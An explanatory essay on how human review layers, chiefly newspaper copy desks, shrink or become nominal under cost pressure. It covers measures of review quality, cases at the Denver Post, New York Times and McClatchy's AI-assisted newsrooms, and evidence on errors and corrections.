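# Why human review erodes under cost pressure, and what kept some of it intact

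## What a human review layer is and the ways it can disappear

A human review layer consists of people whose job is to check work done by others, or by a machine, before it takes effect, and who have the power to change or stop it. Newspapers have used copy editors for this for more than a century, airlines have maintenance inspectors, and some medical screening programmes have a second reader for each scan. When reviewers do their job well, nothing visibly goes wrong, so their value is hard to show in a budget. This kind of job now extends to software. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight of an AI system as deliberate activity in which people monitor the system and intervene when its output or its use creates a risk.

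### The copy desk

A reporter who writes a foreign story that mentions the Suez Canal war sends it to an assigning editor, who probably commissioned it. According to *A Hard Look at Times Editing in the Digital Era*, a New York Times column from February 2017, assigning editors at the paper reframe stories, perhaps rewrite them, find the holes, review the sources and question the facts. But the editor has usually discussed the story with the reporter already, and may read what the two of them meant instead of what is written.

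The copy desk, which comes next, checks stories for accuracy, clarity, legal problems and style. (In Britain and Australia its staff are called sub-editors.) Its terms "rim" and "slot" come from the horseshoe-shaped desks that copy editors once used. Sexsmith writes in the *Ryerson Review of Journalism* that at Toronto's *Globe and Mail* in 1972, about 15 copy editors sat around the outside of the desk, the rim, and the slot editor sat inside it.

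A rim editor reads a story for grammar, spelling, flow and libel, and writes its headline and captions. In The Washington Times' *Unsung heroes* (2003), the foreign editor David W. Jones recalled copy editors coming to his desk to point out, for example, that the Suez war took place in 1956, that Everest is 29,035 feet high, or that a name was spelled two ways in one article. Some catches concern judgement more than fact. At the New York Times, a feature meant to show the mood of the country through 11 portraits reached the copy desk with ten men in it, and a copy editor noticed the imbalance.

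The copy chief, who is said to be "in the slot", then reads the story again and rewrites the headline if it misses the point. Finally, a proofreader reads the proof, a copy of the finished page, to see whether the story still makes sense in case someone in production has cut the final paragraphs to make it fit. At the *Globe and Mail* in 1972, at least six people saw a story before it was printed. At the *New York Times* in early 2017, most stories had three editors, and a front-page story could have six or more.

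### Four properties

Four measurable properties describe a review layer well enough to compare review at a copy desk with review in an aircraft hangar.

Coverage is the share of output that a reviewer sees before release. It can be total. In *I have a front-row seat to Norway's cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment*, Trattner (2026) describes a newsroom that uses AI on more than 200 stories a day and still has a person check every one. Coverage can also be partial by design. The US airline rules in eCFR's *Maintenance, Preventive Maintenance, and Alterations* require each airline to list the work that needs a separate inspection, including at least any work that could endanger the aircraft if done badly. Where software selects the items a person sees, coverage depends on the software's settings. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI in public services, argues that oversight depends partly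 on which outputs reach reviewers, and that appointing competent people does not settle this.

On a typical night in 2003, five to seven rim editors and two to four slot editors at the Washington Times handled 80 to 100 stories in a shift of about eight hours. A rim editor therefore had an average of 24 to 42 minutes for each story, including its headline and captions, and a slot editor had 10 to 24 minutes. These averages leave out breaks and the rush before deadline, so the actual times must have been lower.

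Independence means that the reviewer did not make the work and does not answer to the person who did. The airline rules forbid anyone to perform a required inspection of their own work. They also separate inspection from maintenance at every level below the manager in charge of both. Foreman, then deputy editor of the *Philadelphia Inquirer*, argued in a mid-1990s speech to copy editors that they too need their own chain of command, because editors who assign coverage tend to side with their reporters. The US nuclear regulator's rule, which NRC (2009) quotes in a set of slides, goes further and calls for quality staff to have "sufficient independence from cost and schedule" when these conflict with safety.

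Reporting lines are only a proxy, however. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a paper on software security, treats independence as a statistical property of each pair of producer and checker. Let b be the chance that the producer makes an error on a given item, and t the chance that the checker misses it. An escaped error is one that passes review and reaches the public. If the checker decides separately on each item, the rate of escaped errors is:

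escape rate = (average b × average t) + covariance of b and t

The covariance is positive when the items that the producer is more likely to get wrong also tend to be the ones where the checker is more likely to miss an error. Suppose half of a newspaper's stories are easy, with a 2 per cent chance of an error and a 10 per cent chance that the copy editor misses it. The other half are hard, with chances of 18 and 50 per cent. The averages are 10 and 30 per cent, so a manager who multiplied them would expect 3 per cent of stories to go out with an error, but the true figure is 4.6 per cent. Ghanem's test is to plant errors independently of the producer, then divide the rate at which the checker misses the producer's own errors by the rate at which the checker misses the planted ones. A ratio of one indicates independence, and a higher ratio means that the two tend to fail on the same items.

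Reviewers differ in how much authority they have to stop a release. At the Washington Times, the copy desk had the final say on language and headlines, but it referred doubts about content to the desk where the story began, which made the final decision. Airline inspectors have more protection, because the rules require procedures that prevent anyone from overruling them except the inspection unit's supervisors and the manager responsible for both inspection and maintenance. Similarly, *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) interprets Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act as requiring that a human be able to override a high-risk system, not just be present.

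The override rate, the share of reviewed items that reviewers change or reject, is one rough sign of whether they use their authority. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) points out that a low rate is ambiguous, because the work may be good or the review may be ceremonial. Planted errors help here too, because a manager knows how many of them there were to find. They also test reviewers' skill, and the four properties do little good without it.

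### Six ways to lose it

The most obvious way to lose a review layer is to abolish it. Vento reports in *As copy desks vanish, 'the stakes are higher' for newsrooms* that the Texas Tribune laid off its entire copy desk in August 2023. Other editors may still read the stories, but the copy desk's coverage drops to zero, and its time, independence and authority are lost too.

Merging gives the check to the producer or to someone close to the producer. Poynter reported in July 2017 that, under a plan the New York Times adopted that year, a single desk editor would take a story from its early drafts to a fully copy-edited version. This preserves coverage, since every story still gets an edit, but it reduces independence. "Everyone who touches a story now has a vested interest," Merrill Perlman, a former director of copy at the paper, told Vento. John Russial, a journalism professor who wrote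 about the plan for Poynter (2017), said it would also leave less time for checking, because an editor with both jobs will probably favour shaping the story and skimp on the detail. Dean Baquet, the executive editor, answered that more than one person would still see each story, though not three or four. How independent that check is depends mostly on whether the second person comes to the story fresh.

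Some publishers have moved the copy desk to a distant hub. *Typos are only a hint* (2017), in the Columbia Journalism Review, lists Gannett and GateHouse among the US chains that did so, and Sexsmith found that editors in Hamilton, Ontario, handled about 95 per cent of the *Ottawa Citizen*. Distance need not harm editors' independence and could even help it, since hub editors have no friends in the newsroom to offend. It is more likely to weaken their authority. Jones's copy editors could walk over to the foreign desk with a doubt, while an editor in another city has to phone a stranger and hold up a page in the meantime.

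Thinning keeps the desk but gives each reviewer more work. In June 2017, copy editors at the New York Times protested in a letter, which Poynter published, that management planned to cut their number from more than 100 to between 50 and 55 and expected the same quality. If the number of stories stayed the same, that cut would roughly halve the time for each. Extra duties also leave less time for each story. Beverley Spencer, a copy editor at the *Globe and Mail* from 2002 to 2009, told Sexsmith that after the paper merged its copy and layout desks, she had less and less time to ask reporters what a sentence meant.

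An organisation can also check only a sample, which reduces coverage, or check after release, which removes the reviewer's authority to stop anything. Newspapers have long done some checking after release. According to *What Exactly Is a Copy Editor?*, a guide on the copy-editing website The Slot, proofreading usually takes place after an edition has gone to press, so a correction helps only readers of the next one. There is a serious defence of sampling, though. Ghanem proposes, as a hypothesis to test, that at high volume a sampled audit of well-bounded, reversible actions will catch more than a person who approves every item, because approval at that pace turns into rubber-stamping. This reasoning applies better to a web page that an editor can amend than to a libel that readers have already seen.

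That leaves nominal review, in which an organisation records a check as done but gives the reviewer too little time, information or authority to find and stop errors. The Slot says some slot editors look only at the headline and perhaps the opening sentence before sending a story to the typesetter. This comes close to nominal review, at least if it is logged as a second reading. Kasneci and Kasneci call the equivalent in AI systems "fictional human oversight". Reviewers can lose time per item, independence and authority while recorded coverage stays at 100 per cent. Nominal review also leaves a person to take the blame, and Gaube and colleagues warn of an illusion of control in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so.

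An organisation chart shows posts and reporting lines, so abolishing a review layer leaves a visible gap. After a merger, the chart still shows an editor for every story, and after a move to a hub, it still shows a copy desk, at another address. A desk that has lost staff still appears on it. Sampling, late checks and nominal review need not change the chart. A manager, regulator or court that wants to know whether review survives has to ask for the measurements.

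### When a machine produces the work

The load on a copy desk that checks human reporters is limited, because each extra story takes a reporter's time. Automation removes that limit. *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter* (Waugh, 2026) found that one person produced most of a business news site, publishing more than 50 stories a day. That is at least half of what four desks at the Washington Times produced in 2003, when seven to eleven copy editors checked their stories. In an eight-hour day, it leaves under ten minutes to write and check each story. Output can rise as the staff shrinks. *Cutting Local Journalists, McClatchy Embraces AI Content* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that the US newspaper chain McClatchy laid off reporters and editors in the same year that it brought in a tool to produce summarised versions of staff articles.

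A fault in a program can also recur in every item that meets the same conditions, whereas two tired reporters will make different mistakes. Ghanem cites an analysis of about 331,000 programs written by nine AI models. It found that at least 62 per cent were vulnerable to attack and that the models made broadly the same coding errors. A reviewer who doesn't recognise such an error will let it through thousands of times.

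When a machine repeats an error, finding it once can lead to a repair at the source. Repeated errors are also easier to catch by sampling. If a fault affects 1 per cent of items, a random sample of 300 has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one case. If one item in 10,000 contains a unique error, the same sample has a 3 per cent chance of including it. Sampling can work reasonably well against repeated errors if the reviewer recognises the fault and the harm done before the repair is bearable. It is a poor defence against the one-off mistake that a copy editor finds by reading the story.

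### The cases that come to light

This raises the questions of when organisations that pay for review remove it, and what has kept it in place where it survives. Much of the evidence on what removal does comes from failures that somebody noticed. Tobitt (2026), in *AI in journalism*, keeps a running list of AI mistakes that news publications have made in public. Sexsmith's examples from Canadian newspapers also came to light because they appeared in print, including a headline with "Siezes" in it and a report that the Titanic sank in 2012.

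A list of known cases omits newspapers that cut their copy desks and published nothing embarrassing, so it could overstate the harm. It could also understate the harm, because it omits newspapers whose errors went unnoticed. Kasneci and Kasneci argue that many of the most consequential failures of AI systems go unnoticed in this way. The New York Times column said of the coming cuts, "If this new model works, readers will never notice," but readers may also not notice some of the failures.

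A well-documented failure can show how an error got through and which property of the review had been lost, but not how often removing review does harm. Measuring that requires counting errors before and after review is cut, or planting errors and counting how many the reviewers catch, at organisations chosen without regard to their outcomes.

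## How newspapers dismantled their copy desks

American copy editors took on other duties before their numbers fell. The job categories in the American Society of News Editors (ASNE) census of US daily newspapers, which began in 1978, give a rough record of the change. By 1998 ASNE, an association of senior editors, counted copy editors and layout editors together because at many papers the same people did both jobs. In 2007 it added online producers to the group. The American Press Institute's *How many men and women were in each newsroom job over time?* shows that the group barely shrank before that addition, from 10,604 people in 1999 to 10,425 in 2006. If copy editors had less time for each story in those years, extra work is a likelier cause than job losses.

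### Extra duties and unread web pages

When copy editors also lay out pages, a newspaper that outsources the layout can easily lose the editing too. Poynter (2017) reported that in January 2017 the *Dallas Morning News* sent the design of its print edition to a centre in Austin owned by the GateHouse chain. The paper cut 25 newsroom jobs and turned 30 of the 50 posts on its print design team into "multi-platform editor" jobs. Hearst, another chain, bought the paper in September 2025 and within about two months cut the whole copy desk, including sports. MediaPost put the loss at 26 jobs and noted that Hearst would also outsource the production of print pages, which copy editors had been doing. Kennedy noted in *The Minnesota Star Tribune unveils a free live blog* that the paper was adding 18 positions at the same time.

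As newspapers published more stories online, more went out without a copy edit, even where no copy editor lost a job. John Russial, the journalism professor who later criticised the New York Times plan, mailed a survey to 210 newspapers that published online and received 155 replies. BYU Editing Research, a Brigham Young University site that summarises his 2009 article, reports that about half of the papers always copy edited online-only stories before publishing them, and that 15 per cent never did. The most common reason editors gave for skipping the edit was that it "would delay posting", followed by not having enough staff for both print and the web. Most of these stories were additions to what the paper already printed, and they did not fit easily into the copy desk's evening shift, which editors had scheduled around the print deadline.

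### Counting the losses

The number of US copy editors fell by 46 per cent between 2002 and 2012, according to an often-quoted figure from Poynter. Poynter took the totals, 10,676 and 5,675, from ASNE's census and compared the drop with falls of 26 per cent for reporters and 24 per cent for supervisors. It noted that the census category for copy editors had also included layout editors and online producers.

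That caveat matters a great deal. The American Press Institute's table lists 8,866 people in the category in 2012, with a note that from that year it combines copy editors with "producer/designer" jobs. The institute's companion table, *How were journalists of color represented across different newsroom roles?*, lists the two groups separately from 2012 on. The figure of 5,675 is therefore almost certainly copy editors alone, while the 10,676 for 2002 includes layout editors.

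Taking the broad group in both years gives a fall of 17 per cent, which is less than the 25 per cent for all newsroom staff (from 54,414 to 40,566). But this comparison is no better. The group grew by 870 people between the 2011 and 2012 censuses, while newsrooms as a whole lost about 1,000, so ASNE had probably moved designers into it. The fair comparisons are within periods when the society kept one definition:

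| Census years | Copy editors and the jobs counted with them | Reporters | All newsroom staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 to 2006 | 10,676 to 10,425 (−2%) | −1% | −2% |
| 2007 to 2011 | 11,159 to 7,996 (−28%) | −24% | −24% |
| 2012 to 2015 | 8,866 to 6,967 (−21%) | −16% | −19% |

In both later periods, the copy-editing group shrank by about five percentage points more than reporters did, a real difference but far smaller than the one between 46 and 26 per cent. If the group had shrunk only as fast as reporters from 2007 to 2011, it would still have lost about 2,650 jobs, compared with the 3,163 it did lose. Most of the copy desk's losses were therefore its share of a general collapse in newspaper employment.

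Even these figures are approximate. In the American Society of News Editors' *2012 census* (2012), 985 of 1,386 dailies replied, and the society estimated the rest from papers of similar size. By 2015 the response rate had dropped to 43.8 per cent, according to Poynter (2015), partly because some editors could no longer tell how to fit their staff into the old job categories. Poynter (2013) reported that the society also let each paper that used a regional editing hub decide whether to count its share of the hub's staff, so a copy editor who moved from a newsroom to a hub could disappear from the census while still editing the same paper.

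For *The Changing Newsroom* (2008), the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, surveyed the editors of 1,217 dailies and received 259 replies. Of the papers that replied, 42 per cent said they had cut copy editors in the previous three years, and 12 per cent had added some. Fewer had cut photographers (31 per cent) or general editors (30 per cent). Among larger papers, 67 per cent had cut copy editors and only 2 per cent had added any. The result for larger papers deserves more trust, because over half of those with a circulation above 100,000 replied, against about 17 per cent of those below 50,000. However, the survey counted papers, not jobs, so a paper that lost one copy editor counted as much as one that lost twenty.

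Over the same three years, 57 per cent of the papers put more resources into "web-only editing". Some of the lost checking may have moved there, but Russial's results a year later suggest that much of it did not.

In 2016 ASNE stopped estimating the total number of newsroom jobs because, it said, the structure of modern newsrooms made an estimate "impractical and error-prone". Job definitions had changed, chains had moved copy editing and design to off-site centres that the society had tried and failed to measure, and projecting a total from the papers that replied had always been imprecise (Poynter, 2016). The society also began to phase out its results by job category. Rick Edmonds, who had written about the census for 15 years, wondered whether editors were also tired of publishing bad news about themselves. Pam Fine, the society's president, answered that the society no longer had a supportable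 basis for an estimate.

Both may be true, but the falling response rate and the trouble with hubs are good evidence for Fine's account. The census, the best national record of copy editors, became unreliable partly because publishers had moved and merged the jobs it counted, and it ended while the cuts continued. Federal labour statistics are a poor substitute. The Pew Research Center's *Employment in newspaper newsrooms*, which draws on them, puts all editors in one group.

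### The Denver Post, 2012

In April 2012 managers at the *Denver Post* announced they would abolish the copy desk. Poynter (2012) reported that 11 of the desk's 23 people were resigning with severance pay and an improved health care package, and nine would become assistant editors on the business, features, metro and sports desks. The copy desk chief would become a production manager, one copy editor would become a reporter, and another would join the design desk. After 15 June nobody at the paper would hold the title of copy editor.

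Each subject desk was to become what Gregory Moore, the editor, called a self-contained publishing unit. For a routine story, the reporter would write the text and suggest a headline for the web. An assigning editor would edit the story, check the headline and publish it online. In the afternoon, designers would lay out the print pages and work out the size of each headline. The reporter would then revise the story if necessary, an editor would read it again, and one of them would place it on the page. Sometimes reporters would edit each other's work. Moore said a story often had six or seven readings under the old system. It would now have two or three, perhaps more if the stakes were high.

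The order of the steps matters as well as the number of readings. The assigning editor would publish a routine story online right after editing it, and the second reading would come later, for print, so website visitors would get a story that only its assigning editor had checked.

The *Contra Costa Times* in California, which handled production for ten newspapers including the *San Jose Mercury News*, made a milder cut in the same weeks. It kept its copy desk but removed the equivalent of 13 full-time posts. The desk would read each story once instead of twice, reducing the total number of readings from four to three. Some short items might go online without a copy edit, but most stories would still go through an editor who had not commissioned them.

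Jim Brady, editor-in-chief of Digital First Media, the company behind both changes, said the papers were cutting copy editors to avoid cutting reporters and advertising staff. "No question, you're walking more of a tightrope when you do that," he told Poynter, and he doubted that either editor would claim to have a better product afterwards.

Dave Butler, who oversaw the Bay Area papers, objected to more than the cost of having several people check a story. He believed it encouraged reporters to be sloppy. Brady recalled that as a sportswriter at the *Washington Post*, he knew that if he was unsure of a spelling, someone else would catch it. The argument is plausible for mistakes that a reporter can avoid by taking more care. It is much weaker for mistakes that a reporter doesn't suspect, such as a wrong date they are sure is right, and a second reader is most useful for catching these.

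### The New York Times, 2017

The *New York Times* had more money and a growing digital audience when it abolished its copy desk five years later. On 31 May 2017 Dean Baquet, the executive editor, and Joe Kahn, the managing editor, sent staff a memo that Poynter (2017) published in full. They praised "the best edited news report in the world" but said that too many layers of editors worked on the same stories, especially routine ones. They called the system slow, "costly" and left over from a newsroom built around several print deadlines. They planned to offer buyouts, spend the savings on reporting, and bring in up to 100 more journalists.

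A 2016 reorganisation had already consolidated the copy desks, and the copy editors had also read an internal report that called for an end to "low-value editing". In a letter to Baquet and Kahn, they wrote that the report compared editors to dogs urinating on fire hydrants and implied that copy editing meant finding spelling and grammar mistakes (NewsGuild of New York, *Copy Editors Stand Up to the New York Times*, 2017). They wrote that "How's the low-value editing going in your section today?" was a running joke on the desks for months afterwards.

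The insult reflected a reasonable question about what an extra reading finds. If it mostly finds misplaced commas, a newspaper may do better to spend the money on a reporter. The copy editors answered that they also checked facts, reviewed sources and corrected misleading information, and that some of the errors they stopped could have led to lawsuits. Neither the memo nor the letter includes a count of the changes made at each stage, sorted by seriousness, which would have largely settled the question. Management cited trials of different editing structures on the national and metro desks and said that the consensus favoured the new model, but the copy editors called the trials "an open failure".

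The new desk editors would need the skills of both an assigning editor and a copy editor. According to the letter, 109 copy editors had effectively lost their posts and could compete for about half as many new ones. Assigning editors as a group faced no such competition, although half of the new job was supposed to be their kind of work. The copy editors also complained that some interviewers had clearly not read their applications.

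Reporters and other staff wrote a letter supporting the copy editors, in which they called the plan "ill-conceived and unwise" and predicted that it would make the paper more error-prone. At the end of June, many of them briefly walked out of the building in protest. Baquet and Kahn replied that they were eliminating the free-standing copy desk, not copy editing, and that most of the desk's staff would find new editing jobs.

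The protest did not change the plan. According to a memo of 12 July, which Poynter (2017) also published, more than 100 editors, most of them from the copy desk, had applied for posts on the new desks, on a team for fast-moving news, and in an enlarged hub for the print edition. A committee of 14 senior editors interviewed the applicants and placed a majority. A "smaller but significant number" did not get a post and had until 20 July to take a buyout. If too few people left voluntarily, there would be layoffs. Every desk was to work under the new model by the end of September.

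Baquet and Kahn didn't say how many applicants failed to get jobs, and a "majority" getting them is consistent with both sides' accounts. If 55 of 109 applicants get jobs, most have succeeded, but the number of editors has still fallen by about half.

### McClatchy, 2026

McClatchy, which owns 29 daily newspapers in 14 US states, began giving its editors a tool called the Content Scaling Agent in early 2026. The tool uses Anthropic's language model Claude to make new articles out of published ones. According to TheWrap's *‘More Stories, More Inventory’*, an editor enters the web addresses of one or more McClatchy stories, chooses up to five target audiences, and sets a length between 200 and 1,500 words. The tool can produce a bullet-point summary, an explainer worded to do well on Google, or a script for a short video. It made a 212-word version of a *Miami Herald* story of nearly 1,100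 words about a supermarket chain that might retire the scales customers use to weigh themselves.

Eric Nelson, McClatchy's vice president of local news, told a staff meeting in March, "we need more stories and we need more inventory". The company's AI tool can now turn one reported story into several articles, each of which may contain an error that the original did not. McClatchy says on its page about the tool that people must review the output before publication, and its published policy required the same for all its AI work, according to TheWrap's *McClatchy Journalists Revolt Against AI*. In April the company took its AI guidelines down from the *Miami Herald* website. It also stopped automatically adding an AI notice to the explainers, leaving staff to add one by hand.

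Different kinds of articles have different reviewers. At the *Sacramento Bee*, the reporters who wrote the original story check the new version. In April 2026 they approved a new version of a story about sexual assault allegations against Eric Swalwell, then a member of Congress, with a sentence that mixed up different women's experiences. The Columbia Journalism Review's *Erroneous AI* (2026) reports that the *Bee* removed the sentence after publication without printing a correction. Greg Farmer, a McClatchy executive, said that journalists had confirmed that the article was factual, and that an editor had later found it unclear which of four anonymous witnesses had made a statement.

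Software compiles lists called "curations" from several published stories. Editors usually review these lists, and the writers seldom see them before publication. The Stranger, a Seattle newspaper, describes a list in the *Idaho Statesman* that reported the closing of a Boise brewery, although the *Statesman* had correctly reported four months earlier that the brewery would stay open.

Each error is the kind one might expect from the person who was checking. Reporters who know a story well tend to read what they know to be true, and can miss a sentence that attaches a fact to the wrong woman. An editor comes to a list fresh, but may not remember a February report that made one of its items out of date. The two cases show that McClatchy has given the checking to people who already have another job, but not how often either kind of error happens. Ariane Lange, an investigative reporter at the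 *Bee*, told TheWrap that she and her colleagues worried about overburdened editors having to manage the tools while editing reporters' work.

McClatchy has also resisted a firm requirement for human review. The Columbia Journalism Review's *The Fight over AI at McClatchy* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the company crossed out a sentence in a draft union contract that would have barred publishing any AI-created content without human editorial review. McClatchy suggested limiting the sentence to content that AI had "substantially" created.

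Another publisher, Cleveland.com, has made the responsibility clearer by hiring an "AI rewrite specialist". The Columbia Journalism Review's *In This Cleveland Newsroom, AI Is Writing (But Not Reporting) the News* (2026) describes the job as using a chatbot to turn reporters' material into articles, then checking the facts. Making the checking part of someone's job is better than adding it to a reporter's day, but the review is not independent because the same person produces the article and checks it.

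On 10 September 2026 McClatchy laid off at least 90 unionised staff. The Columbia Journalism Review's *McClatchy’s Post-Layoff Future* (2026) counts 17 affected publications. This was mainly a loss of reporting, and the staff figure is a poor measure of lost review because, as Mills Rodrigo points out, it leaves out editors and the chain's 13 non-union papers. Losses at individual papers are more informative. The *Idaho Statesman* lost 10 of its 18 reporters and three of its four editors. Its remaining editor had eight reporters, up from four or five per editor before the layoffs, plus any articles produced by software. The *Miami Herald* lost 20 unionised journalists and five managers, about a quarter of its newsroom, though not every manager edits copy.

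The evidence that AI caused the layoffs is thin. *McClatchy Guts Newsrooms Nationwide Months After Controversial Push to AI* (Patton, 2026) quotes a management memo saying that consumer revenue had fallen by 41 per cent while spending on local news stayed flat. A person close to the decision told the *New York Times* that the layoffs were about business performance in some areas, not AI. McClatchy told the union in Idaho that an inability to pay wages was not the reason. These accounts can all be true if McClatchy could afford its staff but no longer thought them worth the cost. Whatever the cause, the autumn layoffs removed some of the people who could do review, after McClatchy had increased the need for it in the spring.

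*After gutting newsrooms, McClatchy plans to rebuild itself around AI* (Keierleber, 2026) draws on a recording of an online staff meeting on 6 November, where executives described the company's next steps. Paid digital subscriptions had fallen by 17 per cent in a year and unique visitors by 39 per cent. Under a plan named Project Catalyst, the company would put AI agents into the daily workflow, take "repeated tasks off of humans" and automate both core and non-core work. Jeff Dorsey, the chief operating officer, said that this would "provide cash, frankly, to keep the business afloat". The company already uses AI in legal review, which could mean checking contracts, reading stories for libel or both. If it includes libel, software has taken over part of what a copy desk used to do.

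### The reasons managers gave

Until McClatchy's layoffs, managers usually defended cuts to review as a way to protect reporting. Brady did not want to "cut feet on the street", and Butler said he needed every reporter and photographer he could get. Baquet and Kahn wanted to shift the balance from editors to reporters. The census only partly supports this defense, because newspapers spared reporters slightly but still cut almost a quarter of them between 2007 and 2011. At most papers, a reader who accepted weaker editing in exchange for more reporting would have ended up with less of both. The *Times* had a stronger case for the trade because it was already hiring.

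McClatchy has used the same argument to defend its AI stories. It said it had 35 more reporter positions than a year before, according to What's New in Publishing's *How AI Is Being Used to Paper Over a Local News Crisis*. That figure doesn't show who checks the stories, and the September layoffs of both reporters and editors greatly weakened the argument.

Managers also tended to say that the checking would continue in other hands. Moore had "not given up on copy editing", and Baquet and Kahn said they were not eliminating it. McClatchy requires human review. These statements were true, but in each newsroom the work passed to people who had other things to do, and a manager could record the saving without recording the lost reading time. Managers also repeatedly cited speed and the web. Readers do want news quickly, and a story that waits until evening for a print editor may reach few of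 them. This is a sound reason to move editors to an earlier shift, as Butler partly did, but it does not by itself require having fewer editors.

The managers did not estimate how many more errors would reach the public. Brady conceded that quality would suffer but did not say by how much. At McClatchy, Michael Lycklama, who chairs the *Statesman*'s union, told TheWrap that when staff asked how anyone knew the AI tools were working, they could not really get an answer.

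### Were the cuts quiet?

The best-known cuts were made openly. Moore and Butler explained theirs to a reporter in detail, the *Times* argued over its cuts in public letters, and the union at the *Dallas Morning News* accused Hearst of breaking its contract. In early 2026, the *Washington Post* told staff that it would restructure its editing staff and lay off a third of its workforce, according to WHYY's *Washington Post says one-third of its staff across all departments is being* (2026). Even McClatchy's September memo became public within hours.

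But these cases cover a small part of the loss. The copy desks in Denver and New York had 132 people together, while the census group that included copy editors lost 3,163 jobs between 2007 and 2011. Some of the other losses must have made the local news, but many were probably editors who resigned and weren't replaced, or a few posts cut in a larger round of layoffs, and these appear only as a lower number in the next census. Large papers with strong unions are also the most likely to have a leaked memo or a protest, so the public fights don't show well what happened at small dailies.

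Newspapers changed the work itself more quietly than they changed the staff. No newspaper had to announce that it was publishing web stories without a copy edit, and only Russial's survey showed how common this was. Staff at the *Sacramento Bee* found out about the Content Scaling Agent because an editor asked a reporter to review one of its summaries. McClatchy had also "quietly axed dozens of jobs" the previous November, according to *McClatchy’s Machine Mindset* (Korach, 2026). Those cuts came to light because a journalist heard about them. Now that ASNE's job counts are gone, there may be no public record when a small paper leaves two copy-editing posts empty.

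## What happened to errors and readers after copy editing was cut

A few American newspapers, including the *Wichita Eagle* and the Minneapolis *Star Tribune*, tried to do without a copy desk in the mid-1990s, some twenty years before the *New York Times* did. They moved their copy editors onto reporting or production teams. Managers hoped to save money, but also believed that copy editors would learn the subjects they edited and get on better with reporters if they worked beside them. Some thought reporters could edit their own work and perhaps write their own headlines. John Russial criticised the experiment in a 1998 academic essay and recalled it in a 2017 article for Poynter.

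According to Russial, relations improved a little. But too many mistakes got into print, headlines got worse, and some of the papers soon began to rebuild their copy desks. Russial thinks headlines suffered because a copy editor who sits alone among reporters has no slot editor to challenge weak headlines.

The rebuilding is better evidence than a critic's opinion, because managers rarely like to undo their own reorganisation. Still, Russial doesn't name the papers that rebuilt or give error counts, and he had opposed the change from early on. Copy editors had also recently taken on computer page layout, which could have caused some of the same mistakes.

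### The Washington Post in 2009

Andrew Alexander, the ombudsman who looked into readers' complaints at the *Washington Post*, reported in *Fewer Copy Editors, More Errors* (2009) that the paper had gone from about 75 full-time copy editors in early 2005 to 43 in mid-2008. Six more had since taken a buyout, and the need was so great that managers were hiring most of them back on contract. Bill Walsh, who ran the desk for the front section, said about 20 editors used to handle national, foreign and business news on a typical weeknight, but he now had seven or eight on some shifts.

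One story misspelled Rosslyn, a neighbourhood in Arlington, Virginia, four times. Another called the Supreme Court justice David Souter a "ferocious" reader, where the writer meant "voracious". A feature ended mid-sentence, and the front of the local section listed a story on page B3 that was not there. Marcus Brauchli, the executive editor, did not dispute that more errors had appeared. Alexander had not counted them, and wrote only that such errors "seem to have increased".

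Craig Silverman's *The Copy Editing Equation* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2009) pointed out that workloads had also grown, because copy editors now had to handle breaking news and blogs for the web, and a shrinking group of reporters had to write more. It also cited a 2007 column by Manning Pynn, public editor of the *Orlando Sentinel*, who blamed a rise in factual errors on the departure of experienced editors that June.

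Alexander later put less weight on the staff cuts. In January 2010, according to NewsLab, he wrote that they played some role but that changes in copy editors' duties mattered more, including the work of making stories easy for search engines to find. Both changes leave less time to check each story, but they suggest different remedies. A paper that could not afford more copy editors could still have given the search-engine work to someone else.

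Readers' complaints about copy errors rose in the last months of 2009 and continued into 2010, according to iMediaEthics' *Washington Post Responds to Increasing Reader Complaints*. The rise is consistent with a weakened copy desk, but Alexander had ended his July column by urging readers to keep reporting errors, and some of the complaints may have been a response to that request.

### Five newspapers that moved their copy editing

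Justin Martin, of Northwestern University in Qatar, and his student Ralph Martins compared the corrections that five newspapers printed in the year before and the year after they outsourced copy editing. The *Toronto Star* had hired a company in the same city, and the other four had moved the work to their parent company. As the American Press Institute reports, corrections fell at the *Daily Press* in Newport News, Virginia, and rose at the *News & Observer* in Raleigh, North Carolina. Martin and Martins found no difference at the *Toronto Star*, the *Hartford Courant* or the *Winston-Salem Journal*.

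The kinds of correction changed little. Across the five papers, corrections of numbers or arithmetic fell from 312 to 259, and corrections of times or dates rose from 151 to 178. If corrections occur independently of one another, chance alone would produce a change in times and dates at least this large about one year in seven. The fall in numerical corrections is harder to explain by chance, but one such result is not surprising when several types are compared. Layout errors increased at the *Courant* and the *News & Observer*, and the *News & Observer* also corrected more times and dates.

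None of the papers seems to have changed its corrections policy during the move, which removes one obvious source of error. However, nobody assigned stories at random to local or distant editors, so other changes at a paper could have hidden or mimicked an effect. The sample could not have been larger, because only five seven-day papers had made the switch by then.

Poynter suggested that the findings might calm reporters who worried about sloppy copy and alarm the people on local copy desks. The study gives little support to the fear that an editor in another building will miss local mistakes. But because all five newspapers still had copy editors of some kind, it cannot show what happens when a newspaper abolishes copy editing or halves the number of people who do it.

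### How few errors become corrections

Corrections are also a poor measure of errors, because one appears only if somebody notices the mistake and tells the newspaper, and an editor agrees to admit it. Scott Maier, a journalism professor at the University of Oregon, measured how rarely this happens.

In Maier's study, as Slate describes it, researchers clipped 3,600 locally produced news and feature stories from ten metropolitan dailies and asked a main source in each story to list any factual errors. About 69 per cent of the sources replied. They found 2,615 errors in 1,220 stories, about half of the stories whose sources replied. The newspapers had corrected 23 of those 1,220 stories, or under 2 per cent, and the best of the ten had corrected 4.2 per cent.

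Telling the newspaper about an error did little to get it corrected. Maier writes in Nieman Reports' *Let's Talk* issue that sources had complained about errors in 130 stories, which led to four corrections. That leaves 19 corrections for the other 1,090 stories, so the correction rate was about 3.1 per cent with a complaint and 1.7 per cent without one. Many sources didn't complain because they thought the error was too small. Others expected a correction to do no good, or feared that the paper would retaliate.

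Maier relied on sources to identify errors, and a source may call a statement false because it is unflattering. Most of the errors were also minor, such as a wrong age or job title. But even if half of the stories reported as flawed were accurate, the newspapers would still have corrected fewer than 4 per cent of the rest. In a larger survey of 22 newspapers, Maier and Philip Meyer found that sources reported at least one error in more than 59 per cent of local news and feature stories.

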